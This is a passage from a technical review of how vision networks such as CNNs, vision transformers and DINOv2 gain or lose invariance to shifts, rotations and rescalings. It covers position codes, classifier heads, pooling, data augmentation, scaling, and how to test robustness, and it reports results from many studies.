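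The toy layer failed to learn the coordinates with ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. Pawlowsky and colleagues measured distance with wraparound, so every token has the same set of distances to the others. They removed the learned position codes from DINOv2, added ALiBi to each attention layer, and trained the model further to reproduce the original DINOv2's features, with the four most positional channels set to zero. The R² on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06. The positional patterns returned when they repeated the procedure with a fixed absolute code instead of ALiBi, so the result depended on the change of code.

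They also tested segmentation of everyday photographs on a standard benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2012. They transformed each image, computed its features, applied the reverse transformation to the feature grid, and passed the result to a linear classifier. The scores below are the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. "Roll" is a cyclic shift.

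| Model | Unchanged | Roll | Upside-down flip | 90-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| Retrained without position codes | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |
| Retrained with ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |

The ALiBi model's score does not change under the roll, as expected from its construction. The test probably covers only whole-patch shifts, because reversing the shift on the feature grid is exact only if the image has moved by a multiple of the patch size, here 14 pixels. More surprisingly, DINOv2 itself loses only 0.002. Its features contain a lot of positional information, but the classifier trained on them hardly uses it. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the positional part averages out with enough training images. A layer that breaks equivariance in theory may therefore barely affect a particular output.

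However, all three models lose more than a third of their score under flips and rotations. Under rotation, the ALiBi model does slightly worse than the original, although the paper describes it as generally more robust. This fits the analysis in *Eq.Bot*, since changing the position code still leaves the pixels inside each patch rearranged. Some of the loss may also come from the unfamiliar appearance of upside-down and sideways objects.

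Positional information in the features does more harm when labels are scarce. In a test on microscope images of nickel alloys, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a classifier on a few scribbled labels in five images and applied it to 17 others. After the first round of scribbles, the classifier scored 0.29 with DINOv2's features and 0.57 with the ALiBi model's. The gap narrowed with more labels, and the best scores were 0.69 with DINOv2 and 0.75 with the ALiBi model.

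## How the classifier head does or does not produce invariance

Even if every layer before the head is perfectly equivariant to shifts, a shift can still change the classifier's answer, because the head may treat the same response differently at different positions. Suppose the final feature map has four positions in a row, with values 0 3 0 0. One common kind of head flattens the feature maps into one long list and passes it to a fully connected layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum with a separate weight for each value in the list. With weights 1, 2, −1 and 0 for one class, the map scores 3 × 2 = 6. If the image moves so that the map becomes 0 0 3 0, the score falls to 3 × (−1) = −3. A head that averages the map over all positions gives 0.75 both times.

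*Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains in general terms that shifting the image rearranges the inputs to the fully connected layer but leaves the weights where they are.

### Fully connected heads

A single fully connected layer gives a translation-invariant score only if its weights are the same at every position. If a feature map with four positions has a 3 at one position and zeros elsewhere, its score is three times the weight at that position. Moving the 3 therefore always leaves the score unchanged only if all four weights are equal. If each weight is w, the score of any map is w times the sum of its values, or 4w times their average, so the layer is equivalent to global average pooling followed by multiplication by 4w. With many channels, the weight can differ between channels but must be the same at every position within a channel.

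Requiring only the label to be invariant gives a linear classifier little more freedom. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* proves that a linear classifier can separate two classes, including all cyclic shifts of their members, only if every member of one class has a lower average value than every member of the other. For example, the rows 1 0 1 0 and 1 1 0 0 have the same average. For any weights, each row's mean score over its four cyclic shifts is half the sum of the weights, so no threshold can have every shift of one row above it and every shift of the other below.

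AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, which allows another solution. The first layer's units can form sets whose weights are shifted copies of one pattern, provided that the next layer gives every unit in a set the same weight. The layers then compute a convolution followed by a global sum, so when the input shifts, the units in a set exchange values and their total stays the same.

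An experiment in the same paper shows the transition from one arrangement to the other. The networks have 1,000 kernels of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the handwritten MNIST digits they classify. Without padding, each kernel fits in only one place and acts as an ordinary fully connected unit. With more circular padding, the network applies each kernel at more shifts and averages the results. Consistency rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most.

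A fully connected architecture does not force training to find such weights. Mouton (2021), in *Contrasting Convolutional Neural Networks with alternative architectures for transformation invariance*, trained a tiny CNN to recognise the digits 0, 1 and 2. It has one kernel and one fully connected layer, so the 169 weights for each class can be displayed as a 13 by 13 picture. After training on centred digits, each picture resembled a typical digit in the middle of the image, but after training on digits shifted by up to four pixels, the patterns were more scattered and harder to recognise. The weights had become less tied to particular positions, although the pictures do not measure how invariant the network was.

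*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* compares several CNNs on ImageNet and reports a consistency of 78.1% for AlexNet and over 85% for all the others. It attributes AlexNet's lower consistency partly to its fully connected head. But VGG also has a fully connected head and still exceeds 85%, so the head cannot explain the whole gap.

### Global average and max pooling

*Network In Network* (2013) introduced global average pooling as a replacement for fully connected layers, mainly to reduce overfitting, since averaging has no weights to learn. Greater robustness to translation was a further advantage. The last convolutional layer produced one feature map per class, and the network computed the class probabilities directly from the maps' averages. ResNet and most later CNNs put a fully connected layer after the averages. This does not reduce invariance, because the class scores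 still depend only on the averages.

Global max pooling instead keeps the largest value in each channel, which is 3 for both maps in the example. Rearranging a list changes neither its average nor its maximum, so both heads are invariant to shifts that only move the values. They differ when a shift also alters the values. Shifting 0 3 0 0 half a position by averaging neighbours gives 0 1.5 1.5 0. The average is still 0.75, but the maximum falls from 3 to 1.5. Liu and Okatani (2021), in *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation*, note that the same approach works for other transformations, and that several researchers have combined scale-equivariant layers with global max pooling to obtain invariance to scale.

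Averaging can even make up for one kind of subsampling. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) proves that average pooling before the head leaves the global average unchanged if its windows cover the map exactly, without overlapping. Here is the effect of windows of two on a wider feature, with max pooling for comparison:

| Feature map | After average pooling | Global average | After max pooling | Global average |
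|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 3 0 | 1.5 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 3 | 3 |
| 0 0 3 3 | 0 3 | 1.5 | 0 3 | 1.5 |

Average pooling with stride 2 is not equivariant to this shift, yet the final number is the same. This exception disappears if there is a nonlinear step between the two kinds of pooling, just as a ReLU after subsampling can undo the benefit of a blur.

The paper also proves that a convolution with stride 1 directly before global average pooling only multiplies the average by the sum of the kernel's weights and adds a constant. So the arrangement of the weights within the kernel makes no difference, and such a network can recognise shapes only before its last nonlinear step.

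### Changing the head of VGG-16

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 fixed and compared four versions of the final layer. They trained each version on 60,000 images from 160 ImageNet classes and tested it on 10,000 images, both unshifted and shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The loss in the table is the accuracy on unshifted images minus the average accuracy over all the shifts.

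| Variant | Input to the final layer | Trained parameters | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Last feature maps, flattened | 5,243,040 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Final | Averages of the last feature maps | 82,080 | 0.664 | 0.06 |
| Multi | Averages taken after each of the five pooling layers | 235,680 | 0.636 | 0.05 |
| Flat | The inputs of Base and Multi together | 5,478,560 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

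The paper calls Base the original VGG-16, but the parameter counts show that it has a single fully connected layer. Base has about 20 million parameters, compared with 138 million in the standard VGG-16. This leaves unusually few confounding differences between Base and Final. For each class, Base has 64 weights per channel, one for each position in an 8 by 8 map, while Final has one weight per channel. Going from Base to Final cut the average loss by a third.

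The abstract reports an accuracy of 66.4% and a fall in loss from 0.09 to 0.05, but Final achieved the first, Multi achieved the second, and no variant achieved both. Flat received all of Multi's averages but did no better than Base on loss, presumably because its final layer could still use the flattened values. Adding invariant features to a head does not make it invariant if the position-dependent features remain.

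A smaller loss of accuracy also does not imply better accuracy on shifted images. Flat has the highest mean accuracy of the four. Adding the loss back gives about 76% on unshifted images for Flat, 72% for Final and 69% for Multi, so Flat could lose more and still be more accurate. Someone who needs correct answers under shifts might reasonably prefer Flat, or at least want to know the worst-case accuracy, which the paper does not report.

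Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shifted each image by tiling it into a mosaic and cropping a window of the original size. This avoids black borders, but the repeating tiles make the shift cyclic, so the figures don't measure robustness to crop shifts. The benefit was also specific to translation. Under rotations of up to 20 degrees, the two variants with flattened maps were the most robust.

Even with cyclic shifts, the pooled heads' loss did not reach zero. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues investigated this with a small network that applied max pooling followed by global average pooling to MNIST digits. With pooling windows of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size and dropped in between. In tests of Multi on enlarged digits, the loss formed regular vertical bands and reached about 0.04 at a resolution of 128 by 128.

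They attribute the remaining sensitivity to aliasing, and the small network's results on digits support this. On photographs, zero padding may also contribute, since it prevents the convolutions from connecting opposite edges of the tiled image. The experiments do not separate the two causes.

### Class tokens

The original vision transformer, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), classifies images with a class token. This token starts with the same learned values for every image and gathers information from the other tokens in the attention layers. After the last layer, the head uses only the class token. Other transformers, including Swin, have no class token and average the final patch tokens instead.

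Attention without position codes ignores token order, so the class token keeps exactly the same values when the image shifts cyclically by whole patches. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (Chu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes average pooling as inherently translation-invariant, and the class token as not invariant by design but able to become so through training. This wrongly attributes the lack of invariance to the class token.

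The four-position map shows this if each value is treated as a one-number token. In the class-token rows below, each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its value, a simple case of the weighting in an attention layer.

| Head | 0 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened, with weights 1, 2, −1, 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Global average pooling | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Global max pooling | 3 | 3 |
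| Class token, no position codes | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Class token, after adding the position codes 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3.53 | 4.67 |

Without position codes, the class token behaves like a compromise between average and max pooling. Adding position codes makes its output depend on position, and average pooling does not remove that dependence. For example, suppose the feature map 0 3 0 0 shifts to 0 0 3 0. Adding the position codes 0 1 2 3 gives 0 4 2 3 and 0 1 5 3, which still have the same average. But subtracting 3 and applying a ReLU gives 0 1 0 0 and 0 0 2 0, whose averages are 0.25 and 0.5. A transformer has many nonlinear steps between its position codes and its head, so its averages can differ in the same way.

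Chu and colleagues make the same point about absolute position codes to explain their ImageNet results. Switching from a class token to average pooling raised the accuracy of DeiT-tiny, a small transformer with absolute codes, only from 72.2% to 72.6%. The same switch raised the accuracy of a similar-sized model, which replaces the absolute codes with a small convolution over neighbouring tokens, from 73.4% to 74.9%. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, not invariance. Chu and colleagues also call the second model totally translation-invariant, which is too strong, because they use zero padding in the convolution to give the model some information about absolute position.

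Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a head produces invariance. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that class-token and average-pooling heads work about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (Lee, Ham and Kim, 2025) reports that supplying position codes throughout the network, instead of only at the start, raised the accuracy of a pooled DeiT-tiny from 72.4% to 73.5%. Average pooling at the end of a transformer is therefore not evidence that its designers wanted position to be irrelevant.

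Transformers with class tokens and absolute position codes can still be fairly consistent. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* reports consistency of 83.5% for ViT-B/16, a standard model of this kind, and 87.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same data. The transformer's consistency must come largely from training, because its position codes are absolute. The two models differ in far more than their heads, so the four-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of class tokens.

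### What global pooling leaves behind

Mouton and colleagues tested the stacking rule on CIFAR-10 with a network that had no subsampling and ended in global average pooling. Shifting an image never changed the network's predicted label, as long as the image stayed within its black border. With stride, invariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of the stride. They confirmed this by passing an MNIST digit through filters with strides of 2 to 5 and comparing the global averages.

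Because of padding, the pooled output can contain information about position, even though it has only one number per channel. Responses in earlier layers can depend on how far an object is from the image border, so objects in different places can activate different channels. Pooling removes the position within each channel but keeps the channels separate. If one channel is active only for objects on the left and another only for objects on the right, their averages show which side the object is on.

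In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested how much position information can survive in this way. They placed a CIFAR-10 image in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. The network's last convolutional layer has one channel per cell, and global average pooling turns these channels directly into the scores. A second network randomly shuffles the pooled channels before a final linear layer. The table gives the results with zero padding.

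| Grid | Chance | Cell named correctly | The same, channels shuffled | Object named correctly | The same, channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Shuffling the channels hurt the location task much more than object recognition, which supports the view that the network stores position in the order of its channels. The 100% scores do not contradict the stacking rule, because the channel averages could not have differed between cells if the convolutional layers had been equivariant. The borders are the likely source of the position information, since CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, the same as the total stride of ResNet-18, and stride is therefore unlikely to have revealed the cell. Padding that mirrors or repeats the edge pixels also gave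 100%, so avoiding zeros is not enough to remove this information.

These networks were trained to report position. Islam and colleagues also froze a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained a small readout on its features. The readout could still recover the location after pooling. Shuffling the channels prevented this, as it had before.

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, found position information even in the final class scores of standard networks. They moved cut-out objects across a white background and, for each object, trained a linear classifier to tell the left half of the image from the right. It was correct 99.2% of the time with scores from ResNet-50, which uses global average pooling before its final layer, and 98.4% of the time with scores from AlexNet, which has a fully connected head. Yet the scores changed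 little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the scores for a centred object in both networks. A linear classifier can therefore detect an object's position from small, regular differences in the scores that need not change the object's label.

A network can encode position without relying on it. Islam and colleagues studied a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, and ranked its 2,048 channels by how much mirroring the image changed each channel's average. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5%. This model evidently uses its position channels, but position is helpful in street scenes, where the road is usually at the bottom and the sky at the top. In a classifier of whole images, such channels may have little effect on the label.

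## What training and data augmentation teach

Most architectures guarantee little invariance, so much of a network's consistency under shifts has to come from training. Photographs show objects in different places, and developers add to this variety through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of each image. The usual augmentation for photographs is the random crop, which cuts out a rectangle of random size and position each time an image is used and resizes it, typically to 224 by 224 pixels. The network therefore trains on the same object at many positions and sizes, always with the same label.

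### What the training loss constrains

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the network gives wrong answers. With augmentation, the total loss is

Σᵢ Σ_g loss(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, and g runs over the shifts and rescalings that the crops produce. Every term contains a training image. A low total therefore means correct answers on the training images and their shifted copies, but as Azulay and Weiss point out, nothing in it rewards invariance on any other image.

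Suppose the training set consists of the row 0 2 1 0 0 0 and all its cyclic shifts, labelled A, and the row 0 1 1 1 0 0 and all its cyclic shifts, labelled B. The rule "A if any pixel is 2, otherwise B" classifies all twelve rows correctly. The rule "A if any pixel is 2 or the first pixel is 3, otherwise B" does too, because no training row contains a 3, so both rules have the same training loss. But the second rule labels 3 0 0 0 0 0 as A and its shifted copy 0 3 0 0 0 0 as B.

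The kind of rule a real network learns depends on how it generalises. Azulay and Weiss describe a favourable possibility, in which the network learns filters smooth enough to make its feature maps shiftable, so that the invariance would extend to every image. Alternatively, the network may learn partial invariance, which covers only the training images and similar images.

Built-in invariance holds for any weights, so it does not depend on what the model learns in training. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compares two versions of a small two-layer network. The first averaged its outputs over all transformed copies of the input, in both training and testing. The second was trained on augmented data and failed on tasks that the first solved. When the second also averaged over the copies at test time, the two gave identical results.

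### Photographer's bias and typical images

Augmentation might still be enough if the training images covered every kind of image the network will be used on, but ImageNet's don't. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the photographs are close-ups with the face in the centre. They call this the photographer's bias. Statistical tests also showed biases in object position and size across ImageNet's categories. Random crops move and rescale these close-ups, but they don't produce a small dog in the corner of a wide scene.

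If networks learn invariance only around their training images, they should be more sensitive to shifts in unusual photographs. To test this, Azulay and Weiss gave each of 1,000 validation images a typicality score, the average correlation between its features and those of its ten most similar training images. They took the features from the last layer of ResNet-50 before the classifier. They then shifted each image by one pixel. The predicted label almost never changed for the most typical images, but the chance of a change approached 30% for the least typical. The pattern was much the same in three networks.

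All these images were ordinary crops, so black borders and other artefacts of the test did not cause the result. Unusual images are probably more sensitive partly because they are harder to classify, with scores so close between two classes that any disturbance changes the label. However, the top class's probability also changed more, on average, for less typical images, and typicality predicted sensitivity better than a network's confidence did.

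Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, one on CIFAR-10 images randomly shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on CIFAR-10 images randomly enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation reduced sensitivity to one-pixel shifts mainly for images made in the same way, and Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that either augmented network had learned translation invariance in general. By contrast, a smaller network without subsampling was exactly invariant, even for images at sizes it had never seen in training. The same network with subsampling had about the same accuracy, roughly 80%.

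Much larger models show a similar dependence on familiarity. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested six vision-language models, which process images and text together, on written characters at different sizes. The models were nearly perfect on printed and handwritten English letters but did much worse on Omniglot, a collection of characters from many less familiar alphabets. Most of them had handled the same Omniglot characters almost perfectly when the size did not change.

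### The case that training matters more than architecture

Other experiments suggest that invariance comes mostly from training. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, placed MNIST digits in a 40 by 40 frame, shifted each one by up to 10 pixels in every direction, and measured how much the network's class scores changed. Dividing this change by the typical distance between the scores of different classes gives 0 for perfect invariance and about 1 when shifting a digit changes the scores as much as replacing it with a digit from another class. Plotting this value for every shift gives a translation-sensitivity map.

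Five small CNNs, with one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers, were each trained twice. The first training set had 50,000 centred digits, and the second had four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, which kept the total the same. Every network trained on shifted digits was clearly more invariant than every network trained on centred ones, even when the former had one convolutional layer and no pooling and the latter had two convolutional and two pooling layers. Extra depth helped only the networks trained on shifted digits.

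All five networks had a fully connected layer after the convolutions, so none had invariance built in. These results therefore don't show that architecture is unimportant in general.

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested the old belief that pooling layers make CNNs stable to deformation. They distorted ImageNet photographs by moving the points of a 5 by 5 grid up to 10 pixels in each direction and bending the image smoothly to follow. Then they measured how much each layer's features changed, relative to how much they differed between two unrelated images. Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable than networks that used strided convolutions instead. After training, the two were about equally stable at every layer. The pooled networks had become more sensitive during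 training, which suggests that pooling had made them too stable for the task.

The networks adjusted their stability largely through the smoothness of their filters. A smooth filter works much like a blur followed by a coarser filter, so it can replace a pooling layer. Ruderman and colleagues found that smoothing the random starting filters made untrained networks more stable. They also found that stronger distortions led to smoother filters in artificial tasks where each class consisted of distorted copies of one digit. This is at least part of the favourable outcome that Azulay and Weiss describe. But the measurements are averages over random distortions, so they could miss the most harmful shifts.

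The labels also affected how stable networks were to distortion. When Ruderman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, those with different downsampling layers no longer converged to the same pattern of stability. Architecture had much more influence when the task gave networks no reason to treat distorted images alike.

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) separated the effects of architecture, training images and augmentation on the invariance of ImageNet models. They compared a ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, each untrained, trained without augmentation, and trained with random crops and mirror images. Their invariance score is 1 if a transformation leaves an image's features unchanged and 0 if the features before and after differ as much as those of two random images. Training without augmentation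 raised translation invariance in both architectures, and augmentation added only a little more. The trained transformer even scored slightly higher than the ResNet. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the training images are the main source of invariance.

However, training lowered invariance to rotation and shear. To see why, they searched for transformations that make one image more similar to another of the same class. Training tended to increase invariance to these transformations and not to others. For velvet and wool, the best single transformation was rotation, as one might expect for fabrics with no fixed orientation. Learned invariance therefore follows the variation in the training set, which can differ from class to class.

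They also took the random crop apart to find out which ingredient improves a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Crops used in training | Position varies | Size varies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed crop from the centre | No | No | 63.5% |
| Random size, from the centre | No | Yes | 67.8% |
| Fixed size, random position | Yes | No | 67.9% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then fixed crop from the centre | Yes | No | 69.1% |
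| Shift of up to 30%, then random size from the centre | Yes | Yes | 69.3% |
| Standard random crop | Yes | Yes | 70.1% |

Shifts alone recover 5.7 of the 6.6 points that the standard crop adds. If convolution had already made the network translation-invariant, training on shifted images should have helped much less. Some of the gain may have another cause, since a shifted crop also brings in new background and makes the training images harder to memorise.

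### New objects at untrained positions

Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network can learn an object in one place and recognise it in another. They call this "online" invariance and distinguish it from "trained" invariance. The experiments above did not test it. Biscione and Bowers placed objects 50 pixels wide on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. Each network learned to classify the objects at a single position near the left edge, then had to recognise them all over the canvas.

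Networks that started from random weights mostly failed at positions other than the one used in training, except for DenseNet-121, a CNN in which every layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case. On handwritten letters, for example, VGG-16's accuracy over the whole canvas averaged 84% with pretraining and 5% without it (guessing would give about 4%).

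Biscione and Bowers suspected that networks pretrained on ImageNet became invariant to translation because of the random crops used in training, so they replaced ImageNet with simple datasets whose objects appeared all over the canvas. In most cases, pretraining on these datasets also produced invariance. A VGG-16 pretrained on translated letters and then trained on digits at one position recognised the digits elsewhere with 97% accuracy. The digits were new classes, so the invariance learned in pretraining was not tied to particular objects.

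The ability was easy to lose. When a network pretrained on translated images of 3D objects was trained further on the same objects at one position, its accuracy over the whole canvas fell from at least 95% to 80%. To separate learning from forgetting, Biscione and Bowers compared features directly, using a score that is 1 if shifted copies of an object have identical features and 0 if their features differ as much as those of two different objects. For objects from unfamiliar datasets, the score was below 0.2 in almost all untrained networks and averaged 0.83 after pretraining. It dropped again after training at one position. Adapting a pretrained model to images from a fixed camera, with the object always in the same place, could therefore remove much of its invariance.

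In two further experiments, Biscione and Bowers found that the network did not become fully invariant when pretraining confined some or all letters to part of the canvas. In one, they divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each. Although letters appeared across the whole canvas, the network did not learn to recognise them outside their own areas. In the other, some letters appeared all over the canvas while the rest stayed in the upper-right quadrant. The network learned to recognise the first group everywhere but did not become fully invariant for the confined letters. This is likely because position helped predict the class in both experiments, so minimising the loss did not require the network to ignore it.

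In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones from one class. A fully connected network, a CNN and a vision transformer all recognised the missing pose far less often than ordinary test images. Accuracy improved with more angles.

Their theory explains this by treating a very wide network as a method that labels a new image by its similarity to the training images. With eight angles, the closest views to an upright 5 missing from training are 5s tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright digit of another class may resemble it more. With many angles, the training set always includes a 5 at nearly the same tilt. The network then succeeds by interpolating between neighbouring views, without learning that rotation leaves a digit's identity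 unchanged. Classes with few examples have a similar problem. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found that networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones, even with methods that compensate for the imbalance.

### How the findings fit together

Both sides are right about the images they tested. Kauderer-Abrams used test digits from the same dataset as the training digits, and Bouchacourt and colleagues used ImageNet photographs. Azulay and Weiss also found very little sensitivity on typical images. We would expect these results if the networks were partially invariant. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) likewise found that, in networks that classify transformed images correctly, invariance depended strongly on the input and became unreliable when the kind of input changed.

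Online invariance can be reconciled with this, even though the objects were new. In the experiments with simple pretraining sets, only their shapes were unfamiliar, and they had the same size and black background as the pretraining objects. Azulay and Weiss changed the size and background, and in their tests the invariance did not carry over. The two tests also measure different things. Recognising a letter on the other side of the canvas requires features that stay approximately the same after a large shift, but an average accuracy of 84% is compatible with labels that flip when the letter moves by one pixel. Pretraining can teach a network to ignore rough position without removing the aliasing that causes such flips.

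Two theoretical results show that augmentation can produce exact symmetry in the average output of an ensemble. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that the average output of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is equivariant on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, if training covers all the transformations. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the requirement of infinite width. Roughly, for every network that treats an unfamiliar image in one way, an equally likely network treats the shifted image in that way, so the differences cancel in the average. They don't cancel within a single network, which is what people usually deploy. Random crops also don't cover the complete set of transformations that the theorems require.

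What a model learns from augmentation also depends on how the input represents position. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 3D shapes given as lists of point coordinates. The transformers learned invariance to shifts, rotations and rescalings from a few augmented copies, and much of this invariance held for transformations larger than any in training. A model can remove a shift from coordinates by subtracting one point from another. Pixel grids allow no such simple operation, so the result may not carry over to images.

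### What increases learned equivariance

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert measured equivariance in intermediate layers as well as at the output. For each channel, they correlated the response to a transformed image with the transformed response to the original image.

One study trained ResNet-44 networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and tested them on shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of transformations, raised translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Mirroring images had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers. An augmentation can therefore improve accuracy without increasing translation equivariance.

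Narrower networks learned more equivariant intermediate features than networks with up to eight times as many channels, although the final layers were about equally invariant. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network must use its channels efficiently, and that learning equivariant features is one way to do so. The four CNNs they tested were also more equivariant in the early and middle layers than a vision transformer and a related model, as one would expect from the convolutions.

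One study trained small CNNs on upright digits, on rotated digits with the usual labels, and on rotated digits whose labels included the angle. Surprisingly, the three networks were about equally rotation-equivariant until the last layers. They apparently dealt with rotation near the output, so features from their earlier layers would be a poor starting point for another task that needs rotation equivariance. In other settings, augmentation can affect layers further from the output. *SEIS* (2026) trained a segmentation network on photographs with and without shifts, rotations and similar transformations, and found that augmentation doubled an invariance score at the end of the encoder, from about 0.09 to 0.18.

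### Whether scale removes the need for built-in symmetry

Larger models and datasets improve equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) evaluated 410 image classifiers and found that model size, dataset size and training method affected equivariance more than blurring before subsampling did. But the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew for images from outside the training distribution. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that one-pixel shifts still often changed the features of a model trained on two billion images.

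The most careful comparison at scale comes from physics simulation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how colliding objects move, with and without built-in symmetry under 3D shifts, rotations and reflections. With little data, the equivariant model did much better, but augmentation closed the gap after enough passes through the data. With unlimited data, the equivariant model was still better at every computing budget over a thousandfold range. However, they measured these budgets in arithmetic operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, so the advantage is partly theoretical.

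*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale in models that predict the forces between atoms. Error fell faster with scale in architectures that had more symmetry. Training with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not bring the same benefit. Both studies concern problems with exact symmetries, whereas photographs have a preferred orientation and objects can leave the frame.

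Most recent image experiments test rotation, and few isolate the effect of built-in symmetry. In *REViT* (2026), a transformer with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry reached 79.3% on ImageNet, against 72.1% for a standard transformer trained with rotated and mirrored images, but it also used convolutions, which could explain much of the difference. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) makes a closer comparison by adding symmetry under quarter turns to ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. Averaged over nine datasets, built-in invariance beat augmentation with quarter turns by 13 percentage points. More than half of that gap arose because augmentation made the ordinary network 7.7 points worse. The models had under 8 million parameters, so they may have lacked the capacity to learn every orientation separately, and the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

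*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt et al., 2025) tested larger transformers, with hundreds of millions of parameters. Building in invariance to quarter turns and reflections left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.7% against 84.6%, and cut computation by nearly 40%. On randomly rotated test images, the standard model lost 12.6 points and the invariant one lost nothing. Neither model had trained on rotated images, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss augmentation would have prevented. A third version, with the symmetry built into only the first half of its layers, scored highest on upright photographs, at 85.0%, but lost 13.4 points on rotated ones.

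## Testing predictions under small shifts, rotations and rescalings

Neither architecture nor training guarantees that an ordinary network's predictions stay the same after a small camera movement, so anyone judging a claim that they do has to test it. The basic test is to transform each image slightly, run the network again and compare the outputs. The result depends heavily on the details of the test. For DINOv2, the failure rate under one-pixel shifts is 2.4% by one reasonable measure and 37.6% by another.

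### Setting up the test

The test transformations should match the robustness claim. A claim about small camera movements should be tested with crop shifts of a few pixels, preferably along with small rotations and changes of size. Each kind of transformation needs its own test, because a gain on one may not carry over to the others. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, for example, the pooled heads that helped under translation brought no clear benefit when the image size changed.

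The test should also include shifts that are not multiples of the network's total stride or patch size. A network with a total stride of 32 will tend to do well on shifts of exactly 32 pixels, and a vision transformer on multiples of its patch size. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) shows how much the exact offset can matter when a vision-language model reads text from images. The experimenters moved each image by 0 to 16 pixels in steps of 2, which covers a whole patch. In the range of text densities where errors first appeared, nearly every badly read image had some offset at which the model made almost no errors.

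Any shift that is not cyclic brings new pixels into the frame, and whoever designs the test must choose their source. A crop shift takes them from a larger photograph, which is realistic but makes the two versions differ slightly in content. Moving a shrunken image around on a black canvas keeps all the content but adds an unusual-looking border. Shifman and Weiss used crop shifts and kept only images whose object stays fully visible in every crop, so a changed label can't be due to the object leaving the frame. If a test adds a border, it should resemble the one used in training. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a network with black borders and tested it with mirrored ones, or the reverse.

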